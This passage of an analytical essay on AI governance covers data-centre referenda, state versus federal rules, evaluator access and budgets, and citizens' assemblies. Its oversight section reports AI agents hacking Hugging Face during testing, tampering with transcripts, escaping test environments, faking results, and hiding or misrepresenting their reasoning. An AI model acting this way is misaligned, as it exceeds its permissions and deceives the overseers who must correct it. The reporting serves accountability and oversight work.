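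Many of the margins were large. In Joliet, Illinois, nearly 80% of voters opposed letting the city council approve AI data centres, and in four townships near St. Louis at least 74% voted against future development (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*). Some of these votes, including Joliet's, were only advisory, so councils can ignore them, but members seeking re-election might choose to follow them.

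Places that hold a vote on data centres probably have more opponents than average, but polls suggest that opposition is widespread. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. In Ohio, 71% favoured a temporary ban on new construction. Brown made data centres central to his Senate campaign there, and in South Carolina Annie Andrews nicknamed her AI-funded opponent "Data Center Darline".

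It is less clear how many votes the issue influenced. In a national poll, more than half of midterm voters said AI and data centres were a major or crucial factor in their vote. But people often agree that an issue matters when a pollster names it, and Smith writes that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign.

Local opponents didn't need AI or access to members of Congress, because each resident had one vote on a specific question. They also had concrete reasons to turn out, such as noise, water use and electricity prices. Local votes give the public considerable power over where AI companies build, but very little over what they do with their models. A ban in Piqua, for example, doesn't determine what tests a model must pass before release, and a developer can build somewhere else. Bans might slow AI development everywhere if enough places adopted them, but 41 ballots are far too few.

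### The dispute over a national framework

Supporters of a single national framework argue that a model works the same way in Ohio as in California, so different state rules add costs without adding much safety. These costs, like those of safety tests, would be hardest on small companies. They also argue that the federal government is better placed than a state to handle national security risks and can hire specialists more easily.

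This is a good argument against 50 different sets of rules, but only a few states have laws on frontier models so far. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes most start-ups. The argument is stronger against differing state laws on how businesses use AI, for example in hiring or screening tenants, because these can affect thousands of small firms.

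Critics of the industry fear regulatory capture, and a single federal rulebook would give companies only one set of officials to win over. If state laws remain in place, a company that gets a weak federal rule still has to comply with the laws of California and New York. States can also act while Congress is deadlocked, and they can learn from each other's mistakes. The Campaign Legal Center argues that big donors are keeping everyone else from being heard. It wants better disclosure, stricter enforcement of the ban on coordination with candidates, and ultimately an end to unlimited election spending by companies and billionaires.

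The Campaign Legal Center has stronger evidence of what the AI industry spent than of what it got in return. The center says corporations tend to get the policies they pay for, but AI companies have sought a national rulebook for more than a year without getting one. The argument fits the executive branch better, because AI companies and executives gave millions towards Trump's inauguration and he later issued the order against state AI laws, though he may already have agreed with the donors.

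Part of the disagreement is about what the federal rules would contain. A federal law could set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which stops them from doing so. Supporters of strict regulation could reasonably accept a ceiling if it were strict enough. The Senate draft's power to block unsafe models would go well beyond the transparency and incident reports that state laws now require. But a safety group told Roll Call that the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, even with its audits. Anyone who expects Congress to weaken the federal rules later would also want to keep the state laws as a backup.

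### Whether users, non-users and experts want different rules

If the people who gain most from AI want the same rules as everyone else, their extra influence changes little. There is little room for disagreement about whether to regulate AI at all. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they don't trust the leaders of AI companies.

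Such a large majority must include most users and most non-users. If a share *u* of adults belongs to a group and a share *s* of all adults holds an opinion, then the share of the group that holds it is at least

(u + s − 1) / u

About 49% of adults use chatbots, and about 25% use them daily. Even if everyone who didn't support guardrails used chatbots, 82% of chatbot users would still support them. The table gives the lowest possible support in each group. Its figures are approximate because they combine different polls.

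| Group | Want AI guardrails (91% of all adults) | Oppose a local data centre (70% of all adults) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users (49%) | At least 82% | At least 39% |
| Non-users (51%) | At least 82% | At least 41% |
| Daily users (25%) | At least 64% | No minimum |

Users and non-users could therefore disagree sharply about data centres, and daily users might even favour them. The polls don't show whether they do.

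Using AI doesn't seem to make people optimistic about it. In the Pew survey from February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30, who use chatbots most, were more likely than older adults to expect AI to harm society and them personally. This comparison is between age groups, so young people who use AI a lot may still be more positive than young people who don't. Among all adults, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and about two-thirds thought it was advancing too fast.

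AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public but hold similar views on regulation. In 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences.

| View | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs | 39% | 64% |
| More worried that regulation won't go far enough than that it will go too far | 56% | 58% |
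| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |

This is decent evidence against the idea that people who understand AI want weaker rules. But the survey is two years old, and the public has since become slightly more sceptical of the government. By February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in its ability to regulate AI, including 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans.

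People who agree that AI should be regulated can still disagree about how. "Guardrails" could mean anything from a voluntary safety report to a ban on superintelligence, and Leading the Future and Public First could both claim to support them. In the hypothetical case, the developer, the accountants and the tenants might all want incident reports but disagree about which incidents count and who gets to read the reports. Pollsters rarely ask about such details, but lawyers and lobbyists spend much of their time on them.

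The differences in polls suggest that unequal influence would matter most for jobs. Experts who expect few job losses may see less need to compensate workers or slow automation, and they advise governments far more often than workers such as hotel cleaners do. On safety rules, the larger disagreement seems to be between investors who want light regulation and nearly everyone else, including many experts and some of the industry's donors.

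### How much of this influence comes from using AI

Almost all the influence that researchers and journalists have documented so far comes from money, expertise, contacts and votes. In 2024, when AI agents were of little practical use, crypto super PACs spent about $133 million across 67 seats, so this kind of campaign evidently requires rich donors but not better AI tools. AI donors then copied crypto's methods, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

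Some of the donors got their wealth from owning or selling AI, not from using it to do their own work better. A tenant with the same AI subscription as Andreessen would still not have $25 million to give. Andreessen and Horowitz were also rich long before ChatGPT. The donations from OpenAI's and Anthropic's side are a clearer case of new AI wealth turning into political spending, and they came within a few years of ChatGPT's release.

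AI probably also makes little difference to what a super PAC can do with its money. Suppose a group has $10 million and spends $9 million on airtime and $1 million on staff and production. If AI halves the cost of staff and production, the group can spend the $500,000 it saves on about 6% more airtime. Better targeting could add to this, but a rival group can buy the same tools.

Developers got separate workshops on the EU code because of their expertise and position as builders of the models. The attorneys general who opposed the ten-year ban had the authority of their offices, and the residents of Joliet had their votes. None of them needed AI to have a say, though some may have used it to write a letter or understand a bill.

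The effect of AI use would be easiest to miss in the drafting of detailed rules. A developer can run an unreleased model on every draft bill in the country, have it suggest amendments, and give the best ones to a lobbyist. The lobbying disclosure would list only the bill and the total spent. AI use could therefore account for a larger share of influence than it appears to. But it would have had to change a great deal of legal text to matter as much as $79 million in election spending or the votes that rejected 40 data centre proposals.

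## Whether overseers have AI as strong as those they oversee

AI could weaken oversight without giving anyone more influence over officials. Suppose the state office in the invented case adopts its safety rule, and the developer then reports that its newest model can't help anyone make a weapon. To check that claim, the office needs the model, computing power to run tests, staff who know how such tests can go wrong, and the developer's records. The developer has all of these and decides how much of the model and the records to share.

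### What overseers have

| Overseer | What it needs most | What it has |
|---|---|---|
| Government institute | A right to test models before release, and specialists to do it | Voluntary agreements with developers. $10 million a year in the US, about $80 million in the UK |
| Outside evaluator | Access like an employee's, and freedom to publish | Access that each developer grants and limits by contract |
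| University group | Computing power, and permission to probe dangerous abilities | Few AI chips of its own, and an ordinary customer account |
| Journalist | Documents, and people willing to talk | Public models, records from public agencies, and leaks |

The US institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small division of the Commerce Department until recently called CAISI. Its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes, while others think the arrangement could bring the center more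 money.

Both institutes test models only because developers let them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with them as voluntary. CAISSI also gets some of its tests from industry. In October 2026, Scale, which sells data to AI developers, published a test of chemistry risks through a partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reports that NIST, CAISSI's parent institute, has a platform that grades models on exclusive data. This is a sensible precaution, because developers can train models on test questions they have already seen.

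Universities have far less computing power than developers. In early 2024, Stanford's natural language processing group had 68 GPUs, the chips that run AI models, while Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's leading GPUs by the end of the year. Public supercomputers narrow the gap a little. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has 5,448 chips, but researchers across the country share them.

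Groups can do much oversight without owning chips, because anyone can rent a released model by the token, but the bill can still be too high. Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, the law scholar who proposed a public token allotment, argued on a panel in September 2026 that only people with tokens and GPUs can do the research that holds developers accountable.

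Journalists mostly lack documents, and even the best AI model can't analyse documents they don't have. The Los Angeles Times could use public records requests to trace the heater emails because the emails went to a public agency, but those laws don't cover a private developer's files. Governments keep secrets about AI too. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but had not released the text a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tucker (2026) likewise reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the process remained confidential.

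### An investigation on the developer's terms

In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing them. Two outside groups investigated the agents' behavior: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Frazier complained that the groups had worked unpaid, without all the relevant files, and on $400,000 of credits from OpenAI.

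METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms the main points, but some of them look less damning in context. OpenAI did not pay METR because METR's policy is to refuse payment for such work. METR accepts free credits for using a company's models, and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also confirms that the two groups carried out a third-party assessment.

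| Term | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Time | Three people on site for six days, after an original plan of two days |
| Questions | Seven, including one that OpenAI added |
| Main model involved | No access. OpenAI said its own researchers had none either |
| Data | What OpenAI supplied, including more on request, but no direct access to its systems |
| Staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
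| Publication | Free to describe the general terms. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |

The files were incomplete, but less so than Frazier's complaint suggests. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of the agents' actions. After METR pointed out the limits of that set, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,300 in total. METR checked these and found that they contained the vast majority of the relevant activity.

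The larger gap was that the investigators could not examine how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, whether its safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. A regulator would want to know all of this before deciding what OpenAI should change.

OpenAI allowed METR to include only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning in its public report, while METR's private report to the company had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes it.

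METR also admits that its investigators knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but even an honest evaluator has a reason to stay on good terms with developers if it depends on their invitations.

#### Relying on the developer's AI

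The credits paid for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that the investigators used to read the transcripts. Sol was also one of the models whose agents took part in the attack. The investigators warned that relying on OpenAI's credits could weaken their work (Perrigo 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*). A model that tends to overlook some kind of misbehaviour may also overlook it in transcripts of its own agents. Another developer's model would be a useful check, but OpenAI might not want a competitor to process its records.

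OpenAI also controlled how fast the investigators could work. It raised their limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million, which METR found very helpful. And it switched off filters that had been blocking some of the analysis because the transcripts were about hacking, which METR calls crucial. A university group with an ordinary account would probably have been unable to go further, even with a large grant.

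Few overseers could have paid for the work themselves. It cost $400,000 over six days, or about $67,000 a day. At that rate, CAISSI's whole annual budget would last 150 days, with nothing left for salaries. Frazier's public allotment would hardly help, since $400,000 equals one month's allotment for 20,000 people at $20 each.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026, some developers have given evaluators access before anything goes wrong. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto its conclusions.

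However, Anthropic can still remove evidence from a published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that the redactions existed and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know whether they are relying on evidence they can't see, but they can't check the reasoning.

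OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developer, under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

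The rule about employees protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes it harder to publish a warning that only insiders can give. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are well chosen, but he argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

The developers also pay for some of this work. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). That is at least $200 million a year each, 20 times CAISI's budget. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it. It also thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying its own evaluator, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*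 (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture helps businesses adopt AI, so it has other reasons to avoid a quarrel with a leading developer.

All this is voluntary. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, quote Trump telling reporters, "They're going to be policing each other." The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Desai (2026), in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain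 if they were required.

### Models that outsiders can't buy

Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Many employees no longer think these models can be released safely. Some favour keeping future frontier models for internal use, and others want to stop training new ones. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

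Keeping a model for internal use only would protect the public from some misuse, but it would widen the gap between developers and their overseers. A state office, a university or a newspaper can test a model once it is on sale. Before then, mostly only outsiders chosen by the developer can test it. For example, OpenAI gave outside labs early versions of GPT-5, and Apollo's agreement covers selected unreleased models.

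Disclosure laws only partly cover unreleased models. The EU's AI Act provides the strongest formal powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents, and the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or through independent experts and demand access to the model or its source code. But most of these duties depend on a developer placing the model on the EU market. Under the Act's recitals, a model used purely for internal processes may not count as placed on the market if those processes aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. It could take years to settle whether a model that helps build the next commercial model is "essential" to a product.

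California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it. They must say in that report how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They must also regularly send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are an advance because they give a public body some information about models that are not for sale. But the developer writes them, and the law exempts them from public records requests.

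New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither state gives outside evaluators in general a right to test a model. An office could therefore learn of an incident and still have no way to find out why it happened except by asking the developer.

### Whether AI helps overseers catch up

AI strengthens overseers too, because it lets one analyst get through far more documents and code. The Hugging Face investigation is strong evidence for this. Many of the 1,300 transcripts were several million tokens long. If they averaged 5 million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 160 working years to finish them. Three investigators using AI analysed them in six days. At about $4 per million tokens, roughly what Sol costs, reading them once would cost $26,000, so the credits also paid for many repeat analyses and experiments.

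But the AI reviewers were often unreliable. METR found that their judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers, and that spot checks were difficult because both the transcripts and the AI's analysis were hard to interpret. A search with Sol found 96 transcripts that agents had tampered with in small ways, but it missed several more that the investigators then found. AI had also produced the material it was helping to review, and human employees could never have produced so much in a few days.

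An overseer doesn't always have to read everything. If 7% of transcripts contain some problem, a random sample of 60 will include at least one example about 99% of the time, and three people can read excerpts from 60 transcripts. If only one in 1,000 contains the problem, an overseer needs to sample about 3,000 transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding an example, and AI is very useful for reading that many.

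This works only if the overseer draws the sample. OpenAI chose the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, so the investigators could use them to study the attack but not to estimate how common such behaviour was. They could have estimated that better with a weaker model and a random sample than with a stronger model and OpenAI's selection.

#### Newsrooms, citizens and agencies

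Other overseers have used AI without help from the people they were checking. In 2024, The New York Times obtained more than 400 hours of recordings of meetings of a network of activists who cast doubt on American elections. Software transcribed them into about five million words, and a language model helped reporters find relevant passages, which the reporters checked against the recordings. A small newsroom could not send a reporter to every hearing of the California legislature, but CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom, uses AI to transcribe the hearings and links them to votes and donations.

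In Brazil, a volunteer project called Operação Serenata de Amor began using software in 2016 to scan the expense claims of members of Congress. It flagged thousands of suspicious claims, such as those for implausibly expensive meals. Volunteers still had to check claims by hand before reporting them, and they could not make Congress act on what they found. The software was far simpler than today's models, so a group doesn't need frontier AI for this kind of work.

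Agencies have had similar results. When the Scottish government consulted the public on cosmetic procedures, a British government tool called Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses into nearly the same themes as officials did.

All of these groups already had the records, because someone had leaked them or a law had made them public. AI made the records much more useful but didn't help anyone obtain them. The state office in the invented case is in a similar position. At the prices worked out earlier for the draft rule, it could use a strong public model to review a 300-page safety report about 1,200 times for $20,000. It would find contradictions, but not a dangerous test result that the developer had left out.

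#### What officials can use

Officials' access to AI has improved quickly. In a trial in late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot and estimated that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. But people are poor judges of their own time savings, and a separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no good evidence that the tool had raised productivity.

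In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered US federal agencies a year of access to their chatbots for $1. Even an office with a small budget can afford that, but using the chatbot makes the office dependent on a company it may have to investigate. To keep its drafts from that company, the office could use a competitor's model or, if it has the staff, run an open-weight model on its own computers.

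Giving overseers AI as strong as the developers' would not guarantee good oversight, because developers struggle to check their own best models. People inside the companies told Mills that these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it. An outside evaluator with the same model, staff and records would face the same technical problem. But the evaluator could report that nobody knew whether the model was safe, which a developer about to sell it has less reason to do.

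### Proposals

#### Guaranteed access for evaluators

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. It had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators could run the model Sol but not the main model involved, and their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

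A law could require this access after a serious incident. The bipartisan House draft of June 2026, with its twice-yearly audits, shows that some legislators are willing to go beyond voluntary pledges. There is a precedent in aviation, where the US National Transportation Safety Board can demand records after a crash and relies on manufacturers' engineers to explain how an aircraft works, but writes its own conclusions. Under a similar law for AI, an evaluator would no longer have to worry that it might not be invited back after a critical report.

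The main objection is security. Each additional person with access to a frontier model could leak it, and some details of training would help competitors or criminals. Developers could reduce this risk by having vetted evaluators work on site, as METR already does. Redactions are a harder problem because developers have both honest and selfish reasons for them. One remedy is to send the full report to a regulator and let the regulator decide what to remove from the public version. That would not cost much, but the regulator would need someone who can distinguish trade secrets from information that would merely embarrass the developer.

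Companies could also respond to such a law by keeping fewer records, which could leave investigators with little to examine even if they got access promptly. A right of access would therefore need to come with a duty to log what models do, including during training and internal use.

#### Independent funding

Developers could pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators, so that no company pays its own evaluators. American accounting works partly like this. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but since the Enron scandal a separate board, funded by fees on the larger listed companies and brokers, has inspected the auditors. A levy of 0.1% on a developer with $10 billion in revenue would raise $10 million a year, as much as CAISI gets now.

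A levy would probably be more stable than an annual government budget, since officials who dislike an institute's findings can cut its funding. But the fund would need a governing board, and the largest payers would want seats on it. The fund would also have to cover computing costs. Free credits for the developer's own model could still make sense in an emergency, provided that evaluators also had money to use a competitor's model and that the developer could not see their queries.

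Money would help universities and small evaluators more than it would help METR, which declines payment. It would do little to improve access, because even an institute with $80 million a year can't run a model that its developer won't share.

#### A new Office of Technology Assessment

Johannes Bauer, a former chief economist of the Federal Communications Commission, wants Congress to set up a body that systematically evaluates information about AI, Broadband Breakfast reports. He has in mind the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions from the early 1970s until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. A board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans governed it. In its last years the office had a budget of a little over $20 million and fewer than 200 staff. The law that created it is still in force, so Congress could revive it just by funding it.

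Its great advantage over CAISI would be that it answers to Congress, not the White House. It could tell legislators which claims in a company's safety report have evidence behind them, or what a definition on page 180 of a bill would exempt. Its reports were public, so a tenants' group could use them too.

The old office often took more than a year over a major study, which would be too slow for AI. It reviewed evidence instead of testing products, so a new version would still rely on CAISI, METR or the developers for measurements of unreleased models. Congress could give the new office a testing staff and the power to demand records, but that would make it much larger and more controversial than the one Congress closed.

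## Whether public participation can correct unequal capability

Better-equipped overseers could check what the developer in the invented case reports, but the tenants would still have little say over the rule. The state office could address this by changing how it involves the public, so that the result depends less on what each party can afford. Planners and political theorists have debated how to do this since the 1960s, mostly for housing, local budgets and electoral reform. AI companies and universities have recently tried some of these methods on questions about AI.

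### How much power participants get

In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein (1969) sorted ways of involving citizens into eight rungs by how much citizens determine the outcome. She had advised the US housing department and took her examples from federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods. The right-hand column applies her rungs to the draft AI rule.

| Rung | What happens | In the invented case |
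|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put people on committees to win their support | The office lists the tenants as "partners" in its press release |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the participants as the problem | The office offers rejected tenants a course on filling in applications |
| 3. Informing | Officials explain their plans | The office publishes a guide to the rule |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for views but promise nothing | The office takes comments for 60 days |
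| 5. Placation | Citizens advise or hold a few seats, and officials decide | The tenants get one of nine seats on an advisory board |
| 6. Partnership | Citizens and officials negotiate and share decisions | A joint committee has to agree on what counts as a serious incident |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizens hold most seats or a veto | Residents hold five of the nine seats, and the board decides |
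| 8. Citizen control | Citizens run the programme | A residents' body writes and runs the reporting scheme |

Arnstein called the first two rungs non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power.

She also noticed that much depended on whether residents had their own expert help. In Philadelphia, the city wrote an application of more than 400 pages for federal money and asked community leaders to endorse it at a hastily called meeting. The residents threatened to protest and got a couple of weeks to read it. They then rewrote the section on participation, and won five of eleven seats on the policy committee and what amounted to a veto over plans. They also won more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for their own planners and organisers.

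A chatbot could now do some of what those planners did, and would have read the 400 pages in minutes, but it could not have threatened a protest. Arnstein found that residents had gained a significant share of power in about fifteen of 75 cities, and all but one of those cities gave way only after angry demands. Fung and Wright similarly argue in *Countervailing Power in Empowered Participatory Governance* that fair deliberation depends on the balance of social forces around an institution as well as on its design.

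Fung (2006), in *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance*, replaced Arnstein's ladder with three questions: who takes part, how they communicate and make decisions, and how their conclusions connect to what the government does. He objected that Arnstein mixed up a measure of influence with a judgement about what is good, since consultation sometimes suits a problem better than citizen control.

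One of Arnstein's own examples supports him. Planners in Denver assumed that poor residents who paid high prices at local shops needed lessons in shopping. The residents pointed out that these shops also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, which nobody else nearby did. The planners dropped the lessons and agreed to set up credit institutions. The residents didn't need a veto, because the planners had misunderstood the problem and were willing to learn. Consultation is less reliable when a party with money wants the opposite result.

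### Who gets a seat

The methods of choosing participants differ in how much a party can gain from private skill or better AI.

| | Open consultation | Stakeholder body | Mini-public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Anyone who wants to | Groups that the organiser invites | Citizens chosen by lot |
| What better AI can add | More and better submissions, without limit | Better preparation for a fixed number of seats | Better preparation by single members, and better evidence from outside groups |
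| Who is likely to be missing | People without time or confidence | People without an organisation | People who turn down the invitation |

Open consultation is the form of public participation least able to correct unequal capability. Fung notes that people who attend open meetings tend to be wealthier and better educated than the general public. AI also lets a well-funded party make more submissions and improve their quality.

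A stakeholder body limits how many representatives each group has. If the office gives the developer, the accountants and the tenants one seat each, the developer can't buy another. But the developer can still send a lawyer equipped with the best results of 1,200 AI reviews, while the tenants send an organiser who had little time to read the draft. The office also decides whom to invite, and a tenant whose city has no tenants' group has nobody to speak for her.

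In a mini-public, a group of citizens chosen by lot learns about a question, discusses it and gives a judgement. The developer's employees have the same chance of a seat as anyone else. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the standard practice is to invite a large random segment of the affected public and then choose among those who accept, so that the panel matches the population on traits such as race, gender and education. Private access to AI matters less here, but a member with a good AI subscription can still prepare better between sessions. The developer can also use agents to write the evidence it submits to the panel, which gives whoever chooses the witnesses a good deal of power.

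#### What a lottery can and can't do

A small panel can miss small groups by chance. If the screening software has wrongly rejected 3% of adults, a purely random panel of 40 has a 30% chance (0.97⁴⁰) of including none of them. The office can reserve places for people who were wrongly rejected or call some of them as witnesses.

People who decline to take part are a bigger problem. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a panel that met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and about one invited person in 40 volunteered.

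| | Answered the survey | Volunteered for four days | Took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 734 | 177 | 40 |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| At 8 to 10 on a left–right scale of 0 to 10 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

Volunteers were better educated than other respondents and less often on the right. The organisers corrected for this through stratification, setting targets for each part of the population and adjusting each volunteer's chance of selection to meet them. Roughly 87 volunteers had a university education and 90 did not. The final panel had 15 members with a university education and 25 without, so a volunteer without one was about 1.6 times as likely to end up on it.

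Stratification balances a panel only on the traits that organisers measure and use. The Swiss organisers balanced age, sex, education, politics and canton, but not AI use. They suspect that the technical subject put off people who didn't feel familiar with AI. Suppose half of all people without a degree use AI, but 80% of the volunteers without a degree do. A panel with the right number of non-graduates would then still have too many AI users and too few of the people whom unequal AI access affects most. Members of the Swiss panel also voted regularly, and most lived in households with enough money or some to spare.

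Organisers could add AI use to their recruitment targets and ask about it in the first invitation letter. Paying participants and providing childcare would help too. Arnstein mentions that most residents on the planning committees of the 1960s didn't know they could claim back the cost of a babysitter. But people could still refuse to give up two weekends unless service were compulsory, as it is for juries.

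### Whether educated members dominate

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that large, diverse groups can make better decisions than a few very able people, because their members make different mistakes. She draws partly on a formula from the social scientist Scott Page:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

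Suppose the screening software wrongly rejects 50 of every 1,000 applicants. Three engineers guess 60, 62 and 64. A landlord, a tenant and a social worker guess 30, 40 and 95. The engineers are more accurate as individuals, with an average squared error of 147 compared with 842. But all three engineers guess too high, so their average of 62 is off by 12, while the other group's average of 55 is off by 5.

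The formula holds for any set of guesses, but diverse groups aren't always more accurate. If the landlord, the tenant and the social worker had all guessed below 30, their average would have been worse than the engineers'. AI could also weaken Landemore's argument, because if all members of a panel ask the same chatbot, their guesses will move closer together and they will share its mistakes.

Members of a mini-public also talk to each other, which critics say favours the articulate. The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that some citizens are better at arguing in the rational terms that deliberation rewards, and that listeners take some people less seriously whatever they say. Iris Marion Young, a political theorist, argued that discussion rewards assertive speech and undervalues people who make their point by telling a story. A tenant's account of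 losing her flat might carry less weight than an error rate quoted by an accountant.

In *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, Siu (2017) cites research on juries that supports these worries, showing that better-educated jurors speak more and are more likely to become foreperson. She then tested the worries on five Deliberative Polls held in the United States between 2002 and 2005, with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. In a Deliberative Poll, a random sample of people read balanced briefings, discuss the issues in moderated groups and question experts, without having to reach agreement. Each person answers the same questionnaire before and after.

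Siu checked whether groups moved towards the initial views of their more privileged members. If privilege made no difference, about half of the groups would.

| Privileged members | Average share that moved towards their view | Range across the five polls |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 51.5% | 43.8% to 55.8% |
| College graduates | 54.2% | 44.8% to 71.4% |
| People earning $60,000 or more | 52.6% | 47.9% to 61.7% |
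| White people | 48.4% | 43.8% to 56.3% |

The averages are close to 50%. The result for education is the least reassuring, because 71% moved towards the graduates' view in one poll. This doesn't necessarily show domination, since graduates may sometimes have had the better argument. The measure also counts tiny and large shifts equally.

Talking more didn't help people persuade others in these polls. In the discussions of health care and education, nonwhite participants spoke for an average of 20 minutes each and white participants for 13. Groups with more highly educated members gave fewer reasons for their opinions, which is the opposite of what the arguments of Sanders and Young suggest.

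Later studies found similar results for opinions, but not always for talking time. In 21 Deliberative Polls with 5,736 participants across several countries, groups moved towards the views of their advantaged members slightly less than half the time. In a 2021 poll of young Americans, men spoke about a third longer than women on the first day and about 50% longer on the second. But groups moved towards the men's views only 55% of the time.

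Other kinds of mini-public have done worse. Binnema and Michels, in *Does Democratic Innovation Reduce Bias?*, studied eleven Dutch citizens' summits called G1000s and found that the results largely reflected the wishes of the more highly educated. Crime, safety, immigration and integration worried many local people but rarely appeared in the results.

The two findings are compatible. Organisers of a Deliberative Poll write the questions in advance, while the G1000s produced their own agendas. Education may therefore affect which questions a group takes up more than how people answer them. If a panel on the draft AI rule had too many graduates, it might spend its time on copyright and never get to tenant screening. The office could prevent this by putting tenant screening on the agenda, but it would then have more control over the result.

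These polls suggest that moderators, shared briefings and private questionnaires can keep ordinary differences in skill from determining the outcome. None of the polls tested what happens when some members have much better AI than others.

### Public processes on AI itself

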